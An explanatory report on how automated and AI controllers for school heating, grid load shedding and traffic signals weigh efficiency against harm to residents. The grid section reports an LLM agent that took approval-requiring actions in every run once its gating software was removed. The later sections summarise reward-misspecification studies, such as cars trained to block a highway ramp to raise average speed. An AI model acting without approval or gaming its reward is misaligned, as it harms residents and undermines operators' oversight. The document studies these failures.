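The best independent evidence comes from Stockholm's city auditors. Stadsrevisionen's *Årsrapport 2025 Skolfastigheter i Stockholm AB* (2026) concludes that SISAB has working routines for finding indoor problems and handling complaints. Tenants are very satisfied overall but less so with air quality and temperature, which the auditors call an important area for improvement. The auditors attribute this mainly to missing equipment. Under SISAB's agreement with the city, tenants must decide on and pay for new installations such as cooling. This suggests that the problem is rooms that are too warm in summer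 rather than too cold in winter, which better software can't fix without cooling equipment. The findings cover the whole company, so they don't show whether schools with AI do better or worse than the others.

The auditors also report that the city wants SISAB to help open more school sports halls to clubs, including in the evenings and during holidays. Myrspoven has manually entered school holidays into the software so that it can relax its comfort requirements when pupils are away. This is a sensible way to save energy in an empty building, but a club that books a hall during the holidays could find it cold unless someone updates the schedule.

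A manager's decision to save energy can leave occupants cold, just as an algorithm's can. In November 2022, when saving energy was a priority across Sweden, many people at KTH found its premises too cold. The university responded with an interview, *How you make an error reporting if you're cold at work* (2022), in which the leader of its infrastructure and service unit explained how to report the problem. Cold employees at least know that something is wrong and can report it, much as customers in Colorado knew when their utility locked their thermostats during hot weather.

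### Trials in other buildings

Reinforcement learning has had fewer tests in occupied buildings. The best known are two live experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Mankowitz and colleagues, 2022). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the agent cut energy use by 9% at a university's chiller plant, which makes cold water for cooling, and by 13% in a mixed-use commercial building. The experiments grew out of Google's work on cooling data centres, but commercial buildings are harder to control because demand changes as people come and go.

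The agent first discarded every action that it predicted would break a comfort or safety limit, rather than trading comfort against energy at a fixed rate as in the formula above. From the remaining actions it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, though it occasionally tried one whose effect was uncertain to learn from the result. The building's existing controllers then applied the chosen settings. If no action was safe, the agent handed control back to the ordinary program.

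This approach prevents the agent from breaching the limits slightly to save a lot of energy, but it gives the agent no reason to do better than the limits require. If any temperature up to 24°C is acceptable in summer, keeping the rooms close to 24°C often uses the least energy. Occupants who previously had 22°C would then be warmer all day, and the system would record no discomfort. The method also depends on the agent predicting the temperature correctly, and Luo and colleagues list satisfying the constraints among the main challenges they faced. According to the survey, two experiments are also not the same as a broad, lasting deployment.

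A more recent Swedish trial measured comfort directly, and it used no AI. Most large buildings set the temperature of their heating water according to the outdoor temperature alone. Researchers at KTH built a system that also accounts for sunshine, the number of people indoors and the flow of ventilation air. It sends cooler water to the radiators when sunshine or people warm a room, and compensates for the lost heat when ventilation brings in cold air. The team tested it for a year in a six-storey commercial building in Uppsala.

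KTH's *Why your building is often too hot, or cold* (2026) reports that the share of time within the comfort range rose from 60% to more than 90%, while energy use fell by 10 to 13% and running costs by about 8.5%. Comfort and efficiency improved together because the old controls had been heating rooms that were already warm. This was most obvious in spring, when sunshine can supply much of the heat. A controller can improve both as long as there is such waste to remove. After that, further savings have to come from giving occupants less heat, cooling or air.

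These figures don't show that a simple rule works better than Stockholm's AI. SISAB had been saving energy systematically since 2012 and had run a central control room since 2013, so there was probably less waste left to find, and the Uppsala result comes from one building. The Uppsala trial does show that a field trial can report comfort alongside energy, and cities can use its rule as a cheap alternative to compare with any AI system they are considering buying.

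### Fresh air is easier to cut unnoticed

An agent that must keep rooms warm can still save energy by ventilating them less. In a steadily occupied room, the carbon dioxide concentration settles at

C = C₀ + G/q,

where C₀ is the outdoor concentration, G is the carbon dioxide each person breathes out per second, and q is the fresh air supplied per person per second. Take a class of 25 children who each breathe out 0.004 litres of carbon dioxide a second, with 420 parts per million (ppm) outdoors. If each child gets 7 litres of fresh air a second, the concentration settles at about 990 ppm. At half that airflow, it settles at about 1,560.

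At 0°C outside and 20°C indoors, halving the airflow saves about 2.1 kilowatts of heat, or nearly 13 kWh over a six-hour school day. The saving is smaller if the system recovers heat from the outgoing air, but halving the airflow also reduces the electricity the fans use. The room stays at 20°C, so the agent's reward rises if it counts only energy and temperature.

Occupants are unlikely to correct stale air themselves. Cabovská and colleagues cite research showing that people open windows mainly because they are too warm, not because the air is stale. In a Danish school, displaying the carbon dioxide level did not significantly reduce it in the long term. In the four Gothenburg classrooms that relied entirely on opening windows by hand, the concentration was above 1,000 ppm for 85% of occupied time. The teachers there could read the level on the researchers' instruments, though nobody had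 asked them to act on it. A fall in complaints, such as the one reported for SISAB's schools, is therefore poor evidence that the air is good.

The same caution applies to the rise in temperature that Dig-IT Lab reports. Rooms can become warmer while using less energy if the software stops overheating other rooms or times the heating better, but also if it brings in less cold air. Paccou and Roussilhe name lower fan use as one way the system can save electricity, and the larger saving was in electricity. Slowing the fans is harmless in an empty classroom but might harm occupants during a lesson, and the 4,405 carbon dioxide sensors connected to SOLIDA could show which happened.

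The Gothenburg classrooms where fans adjusted the flow may have had some airflow to spare. Carbon dioxide there averaged 640 ppm and exceeded 1,000 ppm for just 1% of occupied time. By the formula above, halving the airflow would raise the average to roughly 860 ppm, still below 1,000. But the level exceeded 5% of the time would rise from about 840 ppm to about 1,260 ppm, and a controller that checked only the daily average would miss those peaks.

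Control software can also improve the air if its designers include air quality in its rules. In a Gothenburg school from 1893, motorised windows stay closed while the room is below 22°C and 700 ppm of carbon dioxide. They open further as either figure rises, and are fully open at 24°C or 1,000 ppm. Teachers can keep them shut for 15 to 60 minutes. In the two classrooms measured, carbon dioxide was above 1,000 ppm for 7% and 17% of occupied time, and the temperature was outside the recommended range for no more than 3%. Two rooms over one week is little evidence, but the rule is simple enough for a teacher to understand. SISAB has connected radon sensors to its system so that ventilation can increase when this odourless, radioactive gas builds up.

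It is less clear how much pupils lose when the air is stale. Cabovská and colleagues cite earlier research linking poor ventilation and high carbon dioxide to lower alertness, worse school performance and more absence, but in their own study they measured the air, not learning. The earlier research is a good reason to count stale air as a harm to pupils. But it doesn't provide an estimate of how much learning a class loses when carbon dioxide rises from 900 to 1,200 ppm, which a designer would need to give stale air a well-founded weight in the reward.

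## Who bears the cost when an agent balances the electricity grid?

A building can stay warm for an hour on the heat stored in its walls, but a grid has little stored energy beyond what its batteries hold, so power stations have to produce electricity as customers use it. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a brief for Colorado's legislature, explains that demand exceeding supply can damage equipment and cause prolonged blackouts. An agent that runs short of power therefore has to decide quickly who goes without it.

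### From a shortage to an outage

The agent's first option is usually to redispatch generators, having some produce more and others less. Utilities tend to use the cheapest plants first and costly "peaking" plants last. The peaking plants stand idle for most of the year, and customers pay for them through their bills. If there is enough power but one line is overloaded, the agent can switch other lines in or out to reroute the power. It can also discharge batteries, including home batteries whose owners have agreed. Unless the utility leaves some charge in a home battery, the battery can't power the home in a blackout.

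When these options run out, demand response cuts customers' use, and load shedding disconnects some of them altogether. In a simple version of the problem, the agent chooses how much each generator produces, *p_g*, and how much demand in each neighbourhood goes unserved, *u_i*, to minimise

Σ c_g p_g + V Σ u_i,

where *c_g* is the cost of a megawatt-hour from generator *g*, and *V* is the money value of a megawatt-hour that customers wanted and didn't get. Generation plus unserved demand has to equal total demand, and no line may carry more than its limit. Since *V* is the same everywhere, only the total amount of unserved energy affects the score.

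Suppose four neighbourhoods each use 10 megawatts, and supply falls 10 megawatts short for four hours. The agent can disconnect neighbourhood A for all four hours or disconnect each neighbourhood for one hour. Both plans leave 40 megawatt-hours unserved, so they get the same score. The agent's choice may then depend on something arbitrary, such as the order of the neighbourhoods in a file. If that order never changes, A could be the one disconnected in every shortage.

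Small physical differences can make this accidental choice a consistent one. If A is at the end of a long line, supplying its 10 MW might take 10.5 MW of generation because the line loses some power. Each megawatt disconnected in A then frees more power than one disconnected elsewhere, so the agent can close the gap by disconnecting only 9.5 MW there. Over four hours, 38.1 MWh go unserved if only A is disconnected and 39.5 MWh if the neighbourhoods take turns. An agent that minimises total unserved energy will choose A in every shortage, however often A has already lost power.

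### Colorado: 22,000 locked thermostats

On 30 August 2022, Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 of its 1.3 million Colorado electricity customers out of their thermostats. It was over 90°F (32°C) outside, many people were running air conditioners, and a power plant in Pueblo had unexpectedly gone offline. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reports that customers who tried to cool their homes saw a message about an energy emergency and couldn't override the setting for hours. Tony Talarico's thermostat in Arvada was stuck at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C).

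The customers belonged to AC Rewards, a programme that gave a $100 credit for joining and $25 a year after that. It isn't clear whether the lockout affected every member. Boston 25 News reports 22,000 members in total, while KNSI (2022), a Minnesota radio station, reports roughly 45,600.

This was automated demand response, not a learning agent. Xcel Energy's *AC Rewards Program Terms for Minnesota Residential Customers*, an earlier document for a neighbouring part of its business, describes two fixed methods. The thermostat either switches the air conditioner off and on, for example in 15-minute turns, or raises the chosen temperature by a set amount. Neither involves learning from the results. The software carried out a decision to call an event, and nothing in the reports suggests that it made that decision.

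A thermostat set to 79°F shouldn't let a home reach 88°F if the air conditioner can keep up. The hottest homes may have had weak air conditioners, or Xcel may have been switching them off for part of each hour. Either way, a smart thermostat measures the room's temperature, so the software could in principle have given back control of the thermostat in any home that became dangerously hot.

Customers had, at least formally, agreed to something like this. According to Boston 25 News, they could opt out of ordinary events at any time, but not out of the rare ones triggered by system emergencies. The Minnesota terms are more exact, allowing a mandatory event only after the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's alerts reach level 2, when a utility can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. At level 3, operators are disconnecting customers or about to do so. If the Colorado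 terms were similar, the lockout was probably one of the last steps before blackouts.

Emmett Romine, an Xcel vice president, defended the lockout to Denver7, saying that the programme was voluntary, the discomfort was brief, and everybody benefits from a more reliable grid. The lockout was the first time in the programme's six years that customers couldn't override an event. Talarico replied that he hadn't known a lockout was possible, and that an emergency should mean danger to life.

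Denver7 later reported on people whose consent was even more doubtful. Thomas Nunley, whose thermostat locked without notice, said he had never joined AC Rewards or received any reward. When her home reached 80°F, Lisa Bledsoe of Greeley thought her air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a technician. She wasn't in AC Rewards either, but had joined an older Xcel programme about ten years earlier.

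Romine's argument about shared benefit is stronger than the one about consent. Suppose the lockout saved an average of 1 kW in each of 22,000 homes, or 22 MW in total, and a typical home was using 3 kW. To save as much by load shedding, Xcel would have had to disconnect about 7,300 homes, most of whose occupants had never agreed to have their power use limited. It is probably better to leave many homes warm than to cut off power to a smaller number. But on the same assumptions, letting 5% of the customers override the lockout for health reasons would have reduced the savings by only 1.1 MW.

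The programme's rules also affect who makes the sacrifice. The Minnesota terms restrict it to single-family houses with central air conditioning and exclude window units and evaporative coolers. This probably leaves out many poorer households and renters, who avoid the lockout but also miss the payments. Xcel can also remove customers who often opt out of ordinary events, or change their terms. This makes the programme more dependable, but some of these customers may opt out because heat is particularly bad for them.

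The rules don't appear to have formally changed afterward. Romine told Denver7 that Xcel wanted to communicate better and might call more events if summers kept getting hotter. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reported more than 6,300 new AC Rewards participants in the first nine months of the year and didn't mention the lockout. In 2023 Colorado's regulators adopted a goal of 105 MW of additional demand response and complained that Xcel was moving too slowly, according to the Energy Efficiency Business Coalition's *Summary of DSM and Strategic Issues Results* (2023).

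By August 2026, Xcel Energy was promising on its enrolment page that customers could "opt out of any event, any time". In its terms for Xcel customers with Nest thermostats, Google also lets them end an event by adjusting the thermostat and limits the temperature change to 4°F, but it warns that "critical" events can happen at any hour. Neither page mentions an emergency exception. Xcel may have dropped it, or may have left it off pages meant to attract customers.

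The answer matters more now than in 2022 because, as O'Connor reports, Xcel has projected a shortage of generating capacity and plans to use demand response to help cover it. Montalbano, writing for the Independence Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes Xcel's testimony that there would be a 65.5% chance of load shedding in 2027 if the company did nothing.

### Texas: who stayed dark in February 2021

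In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas knocked out power plants of every kind while people were heating their homes. More than 4.5 million customers involuntarily lost power between 14 and 18 February. The Texas Tribune (2021) explains that most of the state has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), and that the loss of wind power accounted for only a fraction of the missing supply. At the worst point, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut about 20,000 MW, roughly a quarter of what customers would otherwise have used. Without these cuts, the whole grid could have collapsed and taken far longer to restart.

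ERCOT gave each utility a share of the power cut based on its share of peak demand, and the utility, not an AI, chose which circuits to switch off. A circuit is a line from a substation, and it often serves a thousand homes or more. Utilities spared circuits that supplied hospitals and other critical facilities, as well as circuits that automatic relays would disconnect if the grid's frequency fell too far. They were supposed to rotate the outages among the remaining circuits so that no one was without power for long.

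Simple arithmetic shows why this failed. If a utility has to cut a fraction *x* of demand and has exempted a fraction *e*, each remaining circuit has to be off for a fraction

x/(1 − e)

of the time. When *x* is a quarter and nothing is exempt, every circuit is off for six hours a day. When half of demand is exempt, the others are off for 12 hours. At three quarters, they are off all day and there is nothing left to rotate. Many Texans consequently went without power for days while people a few streets away, on a circuit with a hospital, kept their lights on.

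Early accounts of the Texas blackouts suggested that Black and Latino neighbourhoods were hit especially hard. The New York Times' *Texas Blackouts Hit Minority Neighborhoods Especially Hard* (2021) cites local environmental groups who said that Acres Homes, a mainly Black and Latino part of Houston, was among the first areas to lose power. E&E News' *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* reports that Gavino Fernandez went four days without power in a wood-frame house in a mainly Latino neighbourhood of Austin. Many people in East Austin doubted that the utility was treating them fairly. The city had confined Black residents to that side of town under a plan adopted in 1928, so a rule for cutting power that looks neutral today could still follow the old boundary.

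To test whether these cases were typical, researchers used satellite images to compare nighttime light during the storm with that of the preceding six months. In the first analysis, areas with a high share of minority residents were four times as likely to lose power as predominantly white ones, according to a UMass Amherst announcement. In later satellite work on small census areas, the ratio was lower, at 1.5 to 3, but still large.

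Sources agree less about income. According to several accounts, poor communities of colour suffered most, but in the later satellite work, areas with higher incomes were more likely to lose power. Both can be true if "suffered" includes what happened afterwards, since richer households can more easily buy a generator, move to a hotel or repair a burst pipe. Losing power also cut off other services. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity* cites a University of Houston report that 49% of Texans lost running water, for an average of 52 hours.

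According to the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, the first satellite analysis found that neither income nor being close to critical infrastructure could account for the racial gap. This weakens the obvious explanation, which is that white neighbourhoods more often share a circuit with a hospital or another protected site. It doesn't rule that explanation out, because two houses on the same street can be on different circuits. Only the utilities' circuit maps and switching records could settle the question.

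The images are also much better at showing where power failed than for how long. They don't show whether a utility switched off a circuit or ice brought it down, and they cover only the night. Outage data from utilities are typically public only for whole counties, which can contain both the darkest neighbourhoods and the best-protected ones. The Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the first analysis, urged regulators to track blackouts in the finest detail possible to identify systematic bias.

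Texas responded mainly by trying to prevent another shortage. Senate Bill 3, which became law in June 2021, required power plants to prepare for extreme weather. It also led the state to identify the gas facilities that supply power plants, so that utilities would not cut power to those facilities, as had happened during the storm. Protecting them keeps more plants running, which reduces *x* in the formula above. But each exemption raises *e*, so if a large shortage occurred, unprotected circuits would stay off longer.

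### What grid agents were allowed to do by late 2026

Most grid software that acts without human approval is old and simple, like the relays that disconnect customers when frequency falls. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning have mostly run simulated grids, including in a competition that tested whether they would raise an alarm before they ran into problems. Language-model agents are newer, and most of them analyse the grid or suggest actions.

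*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) compares several of these systems. One, aLLarMa, helps operators interpret alarms. GridMind passes questions to conventional programs that calculate power flows and simulate the failure of a line or plant. It was tested on standard model networks, and a similar system, X-GridAgent, was tested on an artificial version of the Texas grid. eGridGPT checks its output on a digital twin, a computer model of the grid, and people then review that output.

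Rojas and colleagues built an agent that proposes changes to bring a simulated grid back within its limits after a failure. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of violations by 52.3%. That would help an engineer who checks the results, but an agent that leaves more than half of the cases unresolved isn't ready to act alone. In another of their tests, a language model that scheduled electric car charging without a conventional optimiser left roughly 7.5 to 9.5 times as much requested energy undelivered as an agent that used one. The comparison measures total unmet energy, so it doesn't show whether the shortfall was spread across many drivers or left a few with empty batteries.

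Mylonas and colleagues built an agent that works on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. It can propose actions and, with an operator's approval, start them. The language model chooses from a list of permitted tools, and separate software checks each request and holds back any action that would change the system or send a notification. If the operator agrees, the software issues a single-use approval for that action only.

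They tested the agent on 118 tasks, including attempts to trick it. Their main model succeeded in 93.7% of 590 runs. Across 1,416 runs with four models, no action that needed approval went ahead without it. When they removed the checking software, the main model carried out the action in all 45 runs that should have needed approval. The models therefore can't be relied on to wait for permission by themselves. However, the tasks presumably asked for those actions, so the result doesn't mean that the model looked for equipment to switch on its own initiative.

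No grid operator appears to have said publicly that it lets a language-model agent change a live transmission grid without approval. Mylonas and colleagues note that certified operators normally make switching decisions in control rooms, and that European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, including AI used as safety components in electricity supply. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys power grids and three other fields, and lists inadequate human oversight of agents among the gaps in all four.

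Approval alone would not have helped East Austin. In an emergency, an operator may have only minutes to approve a list of circuit numbers, which doesn't show who lives on each circuit or how long it was off last time. An agent could add that information to its request in seconds. None of the four rules that Mylonas and colleagues enforce covers who bears the harm from an action, although the same software could check a rule that did.

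### Spreading outages, and what it costs

One way to share outages is to have the agent plan in two steps. It first finds the smallest possible total of unserved energy, *U*. Then, among the plans that leave no more than (1 + ε)*U* unserved, it picks the one with the shortest outage for the worst-affected neighbourhood. The operator chooses ε, the fractional increase in unserved energy it will accept for fairness.

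When the four neighbourhoods in the earlier example are identical, ε can be zero. Taking turns leaves no more energy unserved than cutting off A for four hours, so there is no reason not to ask for it. When A is at the end of the long line, taking turns leaves more energy unserved. If ε is 1%, the outage in A falls from four hours to 3 hours 12 minutes, and the other neighbourhoods lose power for 16 minutes each. Equal outages of an hour require an ε of 3.75%, and 1.4 MWh more goes unserved, about 1.2% of the energy that the four neighbourhoods would otherwise have received.

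Sharing an outage among neighbourhoods could require a much larger or smaller sacrifice on a real grid. If the only line into A is overloaded, cutting off the other neighbourhoods does nothing to relieve it, so the outage can't be shared. Very short turns can also make a shortage worse, because when power returns to a cold neighbourhood, all the heaters come on together and the circuit briefly draws more than it did before the outage.

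The agent also needs a record of past outages. A plan can be fair within one evening and still cut off the same neighbourhood first in every emergency, which matters when most emergencies end before everyone has had a turn. Counting each circuit's outage hours over several years would correct this with almost no reduction in the energy supplied. It would also give residents totals to compare with their own experience.

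Power cuts of equal length can harm some residents more than others, most obviously people who depend on electric medical equipment. A utility can exempt their circuits and still cut the same total energy by switching off others, but it quickly runs into the problem that Texas had. Suppose one household in a hundred depends on such equipment and these households are scattered at random. The chance that a circuit of 1,000 homes contains none of them is about one in 23,000, so a utility that spared every circuit with a dependent household would have almost nothing left to switch off.

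Many modern electricity meters can disconnect a single home remotely, which makes a narrower exemption possible. If a utility kept one home in 100 on, the other 99 would need outages only about 1% longer to save the same energy, assuming all homes use similar amounts. But the utility would have to know which homes to spare, and some people who need protection would never have registered.

To help these households in Colorado get through an outage, Xcel sends them advance notice and offers up to $10,000 towards a battery, according to Denver7 (2026). One person Denver7 interviewed estimated that 35 of the state's 52 energy providers could not send such notices. University of Colorado Denver's *When the Power Goes Out, Time Runs Out* adds that customers must be enrolled in Xcel's medical programme, and that the rebate started with whole-home systems and was due to include portable batteries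 by August 2026.

Xcel designed this scheme for planned shutoffs that prevent wildfires, when there may be time to warn people. Load shedding can begin within minutes, so the battery would matter more than the warning. A 13.5-kilowatt-hour battery can run a 350-watt oxygen concentrator for about 38 hours if it powers nothing else. That would easily cover a rotating outage, but Fernandez spent four days without power in Austin, and the battery would have run out on the second.

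## How can a gain on the metric be weighed against a loss to residents?

The usual formula for power dispatch puts a price on each megawatt-hour that customers go without, but no price on cutting off the same neighbourhood every time. Leaving that harm out gives it a weight of zero. A designer can correct this by adding the harm to the score, as the reward for heating software does with discomfort. With several losses, the agent maximises

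G − Σ λ_i L_i,

where *G* is the gain on the delegated metric, *L_i* is the amount of each loss to residents and λ_i is its weight. The hard part is choosing the weights, and a designer who has never thought of a loss has already chosen zero for it.

### What an agent does with a weight of zero

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose objective includes only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another. The paper proves that if the agent keeps improving its score until it settles in a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could improve its score by lowering that attribute a little and using the freed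 resources to raise one the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a junction has 100 seconds of green per cycle to divide between vehicles, *v*, and pedestrians, *p*, and the value to the city is √v + √p, so that each extra second for either group is worth less than the one before. The city starts with *v* = 20 and *p* = 80, which is worth 13.4. An agent told only to increase *v* at first raises the value, which reaches 14.1 when the split is even. The agent then continues until vehicles have all 100 seconds and the value has fallen to 10, but a pilot that ended at the even split would have shown only the improvement.

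Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which people's loss has no limit, whichever attributes the objective includes. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when returns diminish. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. The made-up junction fails the second condition because pedestrians can't have less than zero seconds of green. In a real city, a minimum Walk time stops the loss sooner.

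The theorems also assume that the agent pushes its score as high as possible, which a controller choosing among a few permitted plans cannot do. While there is still waste to remove, as there was in the Uppsala office building, an agent can improve both its metric and residents' comfort. The result is therefore a warning about strong optimisation close to physical limits, and it doesn't imply that every adaptive traffic signal will make its junction worse.

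One remedy in the paper is to forbid changes to anything the objective omits, which is the idea behind impact measures. Another is to keep revising the objective: people choose the attributes where a little more would do the most good for the resources it takes, let the agent work on those for a while, and then choose again. In the junction example, an extra second of green is at first worth twice as much to vehicles as to pedestrians. The city should stop shifting time once the split is even, because an extra second is then worth the same to both. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can guarantee an improvement this way only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. A yearly review of the weights would be slow for a controller that can retime a junction within minutes.

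### A metric that sounds right

Designers can also choose a metric that seems to count a loss to residents but doesn't. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulation of cars joining a highway from a ramp, some of them driven by neural networks trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway slightly, but larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. The cars on the highway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose. Average commute time also rose, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

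Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and letting it merge slows all 20 to 20 metres per second. If the ramp car stops instead and the others drive at 24, the average speed is 22.8. The metric improves by 14% even though the person in the ramp car never arrives. The software in this simulation drove cars, but a signal controller rewarded for average speed could leave cars waiting on a side street in the same way.

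The change was sudden. Networks below a certain size merged properly, but larger ones blocked the ramp, so tests of a smaller network would not have revealed the problem. A city that upgrades its controller should therefore check for side effects again, even if the metric hasn't changed.

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, a video game and insulin dosing. By their classification, rewards that included the right things at the wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, although longer training made a second one harmful. Rewards that used the wrong measure, or measured too small an area, did harm in four cases out of five. In their example of too small an area, a city monitors speed only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. Nine cases are too few for a firm rule, but they suggest that including a loss at roughly the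 right weight matters more than getting the weight exactly right.

A later theoretical paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), gives more reason to worry about small errors. In its main example, the agent gets a very large reward for reaching its goal, but reaching it means spending a long time in an ordinary state with little reward. If the designer also gives a small reward for a stage on the way to the goal, the agent earns a higher average reward by staying at that stage forever. Speed is this kind of stage, since people drive fast in order to arrive. The example was designed to make the failure severe, so it shows that such failures are possible but is little evidence of how often they happen.

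### Counting the people at the kerb

To include pedestrians in the comparison, a city first needs to know their delay. The National Academies' *Pedestrian Operations Analysis* defines delay as the difference between ideal and actual walking time, and Kittelson (2022) calls it easy to calculate.

By the earlier formula for random arrivals, (C − w)²/2C, the average wait with a 10-second Walk signal is 20.8 seconds in a 60-second cycle and 50.4 seconds in a 120-second cycle. Doubling the cycle therefore costs each pedestrian 29.6 seconds. Suppose it also saves 4 seconds for each of 1,500 cars an hour, with an average of 1.2 people in each. The gain is

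1,500 × 1.2 × 4 = 7,200 person-seconds,

or two person-hours in every hour. Dividing 7,200 by 29.6 gives 243. If more than about 243 people cross in an hour, or roughly four a minute, the longer cycle loses more of people's time than it saves.

The threshold depends on how many people are in each car. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) uses 1.52 people per car, which raises the threshold to 308. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists figures from 1.15 to 1.41, which give thresholds of 233 to 286. If the city counts each second of waiting at the kerb as two seconds in a car, the original threshold halves to 122. An agent that counts only vehicles would choose the longer cycle however many people were crossing, even at a junction like the one beside Boston's train station.

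This calculation values every second equally, which is debatable. A driver can do little with 4 seconds, although someone who passes 15 such junctions saves a minute. For pedestrians, the harm may grow faster than the wait. Kittelson's warning level for people crossing against the signal is an average delay of 60 seconds, which a cycle of about 139 seconds would produce here. If danger jumps at that point, a fixed value per second would not reflect it.

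Few learned controllers count pedestrians. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* reviewed 44 recent papers on controllers that manage several junctions, and only two included ways of travelling besides driving, such as walking, in the reward. Its own controller gives every delayed person the same weight, so a bus carrying 40 people outweighs 30 people waiting at a crossing.

Counting pedestrians in the reward can also change which controller is best, so a city that chooses one on vehicle results and adds pedestrians later may have chosen the wrong one. In a simulated grid of four junctions, four designs of learned controller all beat the conventional one when the reward counted only vehicles. Their ranking changed when the reward also counted pedestrians' delay, their longest waits and failures to serve them. A single central controller for the whole grid got worse when many people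 were walking. Two other designs gave the best overall balance, one with the same learned rules at every junction and one with controllers that trained together but acted separately.

### Total waits, longest waits and priority for the worst off

Adding up everyone's time treats one person's five-minute wait as no worse than 300 people waiting one second each. Suppose 101 people use a junction and the city is comparing three timing plans:

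| Plan | Wait for each of 100 people | Wait for the last person | Total wait | Sum of squared waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 300 seconds | 2,300 seconds | 130,000 |
| B | 24 seconds | 100 seconds | 2,500 seconds | 67,600 |
| C | 90 seconds | 90 seconds | 9,090 seconds | 818,100 |

An agent that minimises the total wait chooses plan A. One that minimises the longest wait chooses plan C, which makes 100 people each wait over a minute longer than under plan B to save one person ten seconds. An agent that minimises inequality also chooses plan C, because everyone waits equally long under it.

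Squaring each wait before adding them up, the method that got the cold classroom heated, favors plan B. It gives priority to the worst off, since an extra second counts about five times as much for someone who has waited 100 seconds as for someone who has waited 20. Squaring is only one option, though. Cubing the waits would give the longest ones even more priority, so the city would have to decide how much priority they should get.

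A rule about long waits can also help one group much more than another. *DeCoR* tested this in simulation with a reward based on the longest wait multiplied by the length of the queues. A penalty that grew steadily with the wait cut the longest vehicle wait by 21.6% but barely changed the longest pedestrian wait. A penalty that grew exponentially cut the longest vehicle wait by 31.8% and the longest pedestrian wait by 17.8%. A designer who looked only at the longest wait at the junction could have missed the difference between vehicles and pedestrians.

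Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of fairness, so in *FairSCOSCA* they scored the same signal controllers by several standards. They simulated five junctions on a main road in Esslingen, Germany, and made two separate changes to a standard controller modelled on SCOOT and SCATS. The first gives a busy street less extra green as waiting time builds up on the other approaches. The second helps a vehicle that has just missed its green by ending the opposing green early, then gives back the lost time in the next cycle.

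The first version had the lowest average delay, 114 seconds compared with 127 for the standard controller. The second averaged 129 seconds, slightly worse than the standard, but had the lowest maximum delay, 808 seconds compared with 878. On these figures, a city would choose the first version to reduce the average delay and the second to protect the people who wait longest.

The maximum delay for the second version is doubtful, though. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper gives maximums above 1,020 seconds for both main-road and side-road drivers. The overall maximum can't be lower than either group's, so at least one set of figures is wrong. Riehl and colleagues also measured only vehicles' delays. They tuned the controllers to minimise average delay, so their experiment does not show how much fairer the signals could be if fairness were the aim.

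### Where the weights come from

In research prototypes, the programmer usually chooses the weights. Alsaqabi's controller has three coefficients that weigh getting vehicles through against preventing congestion, and the reward in *DeCoR* has four. A city that installed such a system would need a better reason for each weight than good results in a simulator.

Governments already publish some values that could be used for this. USDOT tells applicants for road and freight grants to value a person's time at $21.80 an hour. In one of its examples, a railway crossing delays 1,000 cars a day by two minutes each, and removing the delay is worth $403,155 a year. USDOT also asks applicants to count harms as "disbenefits", including time lost by people who travel in other ways. A city that applied the same method to its traffic signals would have to subtract pedestrians' losses from the gains.

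Putting a single price on everyone's time doesn't change the threshold of 243 pedestrians, because it multiplies the time saved and the time lost equally. The price matters when the city compares time with another kind of harm. USDOT values preventing a death at $13.7 million. If 100 people an hour cross at the example junction, the longer cycle saves a net 1.18 person-hours an hour, worth about $26. At 12 hours a day, one additional death in 122 years would cancel the gain. No city could detect a change in risk that small at one junction, so the agent would have a weight for deaths but no usable measurement to multiply it by. Designers can instead leave such harms out of the weighing and set a limit.

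Putting a price on time can favour richer residents. Guidance that USDOT first published in 1997 set the value of time as a percentage of hourly income. Suppose a city valued time at half the average hourly income on each street. Saving someone 4 seconds on a street where people earn $60 an hour would then justify delaying someone by 16 seconds on a street where people earn $15. Using a single average for the whole city avoids this, as does using a statewide average wage, which Caltrans lists among its travel-time figures.

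### The price of an hour without power

The price that the dispatch formula puts on unserved energy is called the value of lost load. The consultancy Brattle estimated it for the Texas grid by surveying about 3,000 households and 1,700 businesses. State regulators adopted the analysis in August 2024, according to Utility Dive. The average for a one-hour outage is $35,685 per megawatt-hour, but Brattle's *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024) found very different values for different customers:

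| Customers | One-hour outage, per MWh | 16-hour outage, per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | $3,964 | $1,091 |
| Small businesses | $666,907 | $239,280 |
| Medium and large businesses | $22,721 | $9,463 |

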